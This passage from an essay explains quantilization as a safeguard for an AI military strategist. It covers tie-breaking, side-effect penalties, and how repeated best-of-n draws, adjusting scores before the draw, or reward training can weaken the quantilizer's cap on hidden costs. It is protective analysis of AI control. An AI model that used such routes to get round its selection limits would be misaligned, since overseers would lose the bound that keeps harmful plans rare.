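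When many plans are good enough, the army can score them all equally, but then it matters how the planner breaks ties. Suppose 60 percent of staff plans pass and q is 0.1. If the planner breaks ties arbitrarily, it may keep choosing from the same sixth of the passing plans, making each ten times as likely as it would be if the staff chose. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* defines quantilization so that tied plans share the probability in proportion to how often they occur in the base distribution. Under that definition, no passing plan becomes more than 1.7 times as likely.

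### Penalties for side effects

A side-effect penalty subtracts points for changes that a plan causes beyond its objective. If the penalty uses a broad measure, it can discourage harms that nobody listed. If the army subtracts points for every person who loses electricity, the penalty also counts against plans that would cause deaths by cutting power to water pumps, even if nobody thought of the pumps.

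The army still has to measure the change, or something closely related to it, and decide how many points to deduct for it. The power-station plan scores 66 and the best staff plan 45, so a penalty of 20 points would leave the power-station plan in first place. The number of people without electricity is also a poor guide to whether the enemy will mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. A penalty on all change would also lower the score of any successful campaign, because driving an army out of a province is a large change.

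### Which limits work together

A quantilizer's ceiling on hidden cost holds for any score, so an army can change how it ranks plans without weakening the ceiling. It can subtract points for side effects or unusual plans, limit the highest scores, or correct a forecast after reading the top plans, and no plan will become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. A good correction brings the actual hidden cost well below the ceiling, and the ceiling still holds if the correction is bad. The army must settle any changes before the random draw, because adjusting the score until a favorite plan comes up would be another round of selection.

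Best-of-n doesn't combine as well, because every extra draw from the quantilizer raises the cap, as described earlier.

Reward training can do more damage before the quantilizer starts. Suppose a developer trains the imitation model to write higher-scoring plans, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original. The trained model might then write, 20 percent of the time, a plan that the original would write one time in a million, and a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could choose that plan every time. Developers of commercial language models commonly use this kind of training, usually to please users. An AI strategist would be safer if its developers trained the model only to imitate staffs and left all selection by score to the quantilizer.
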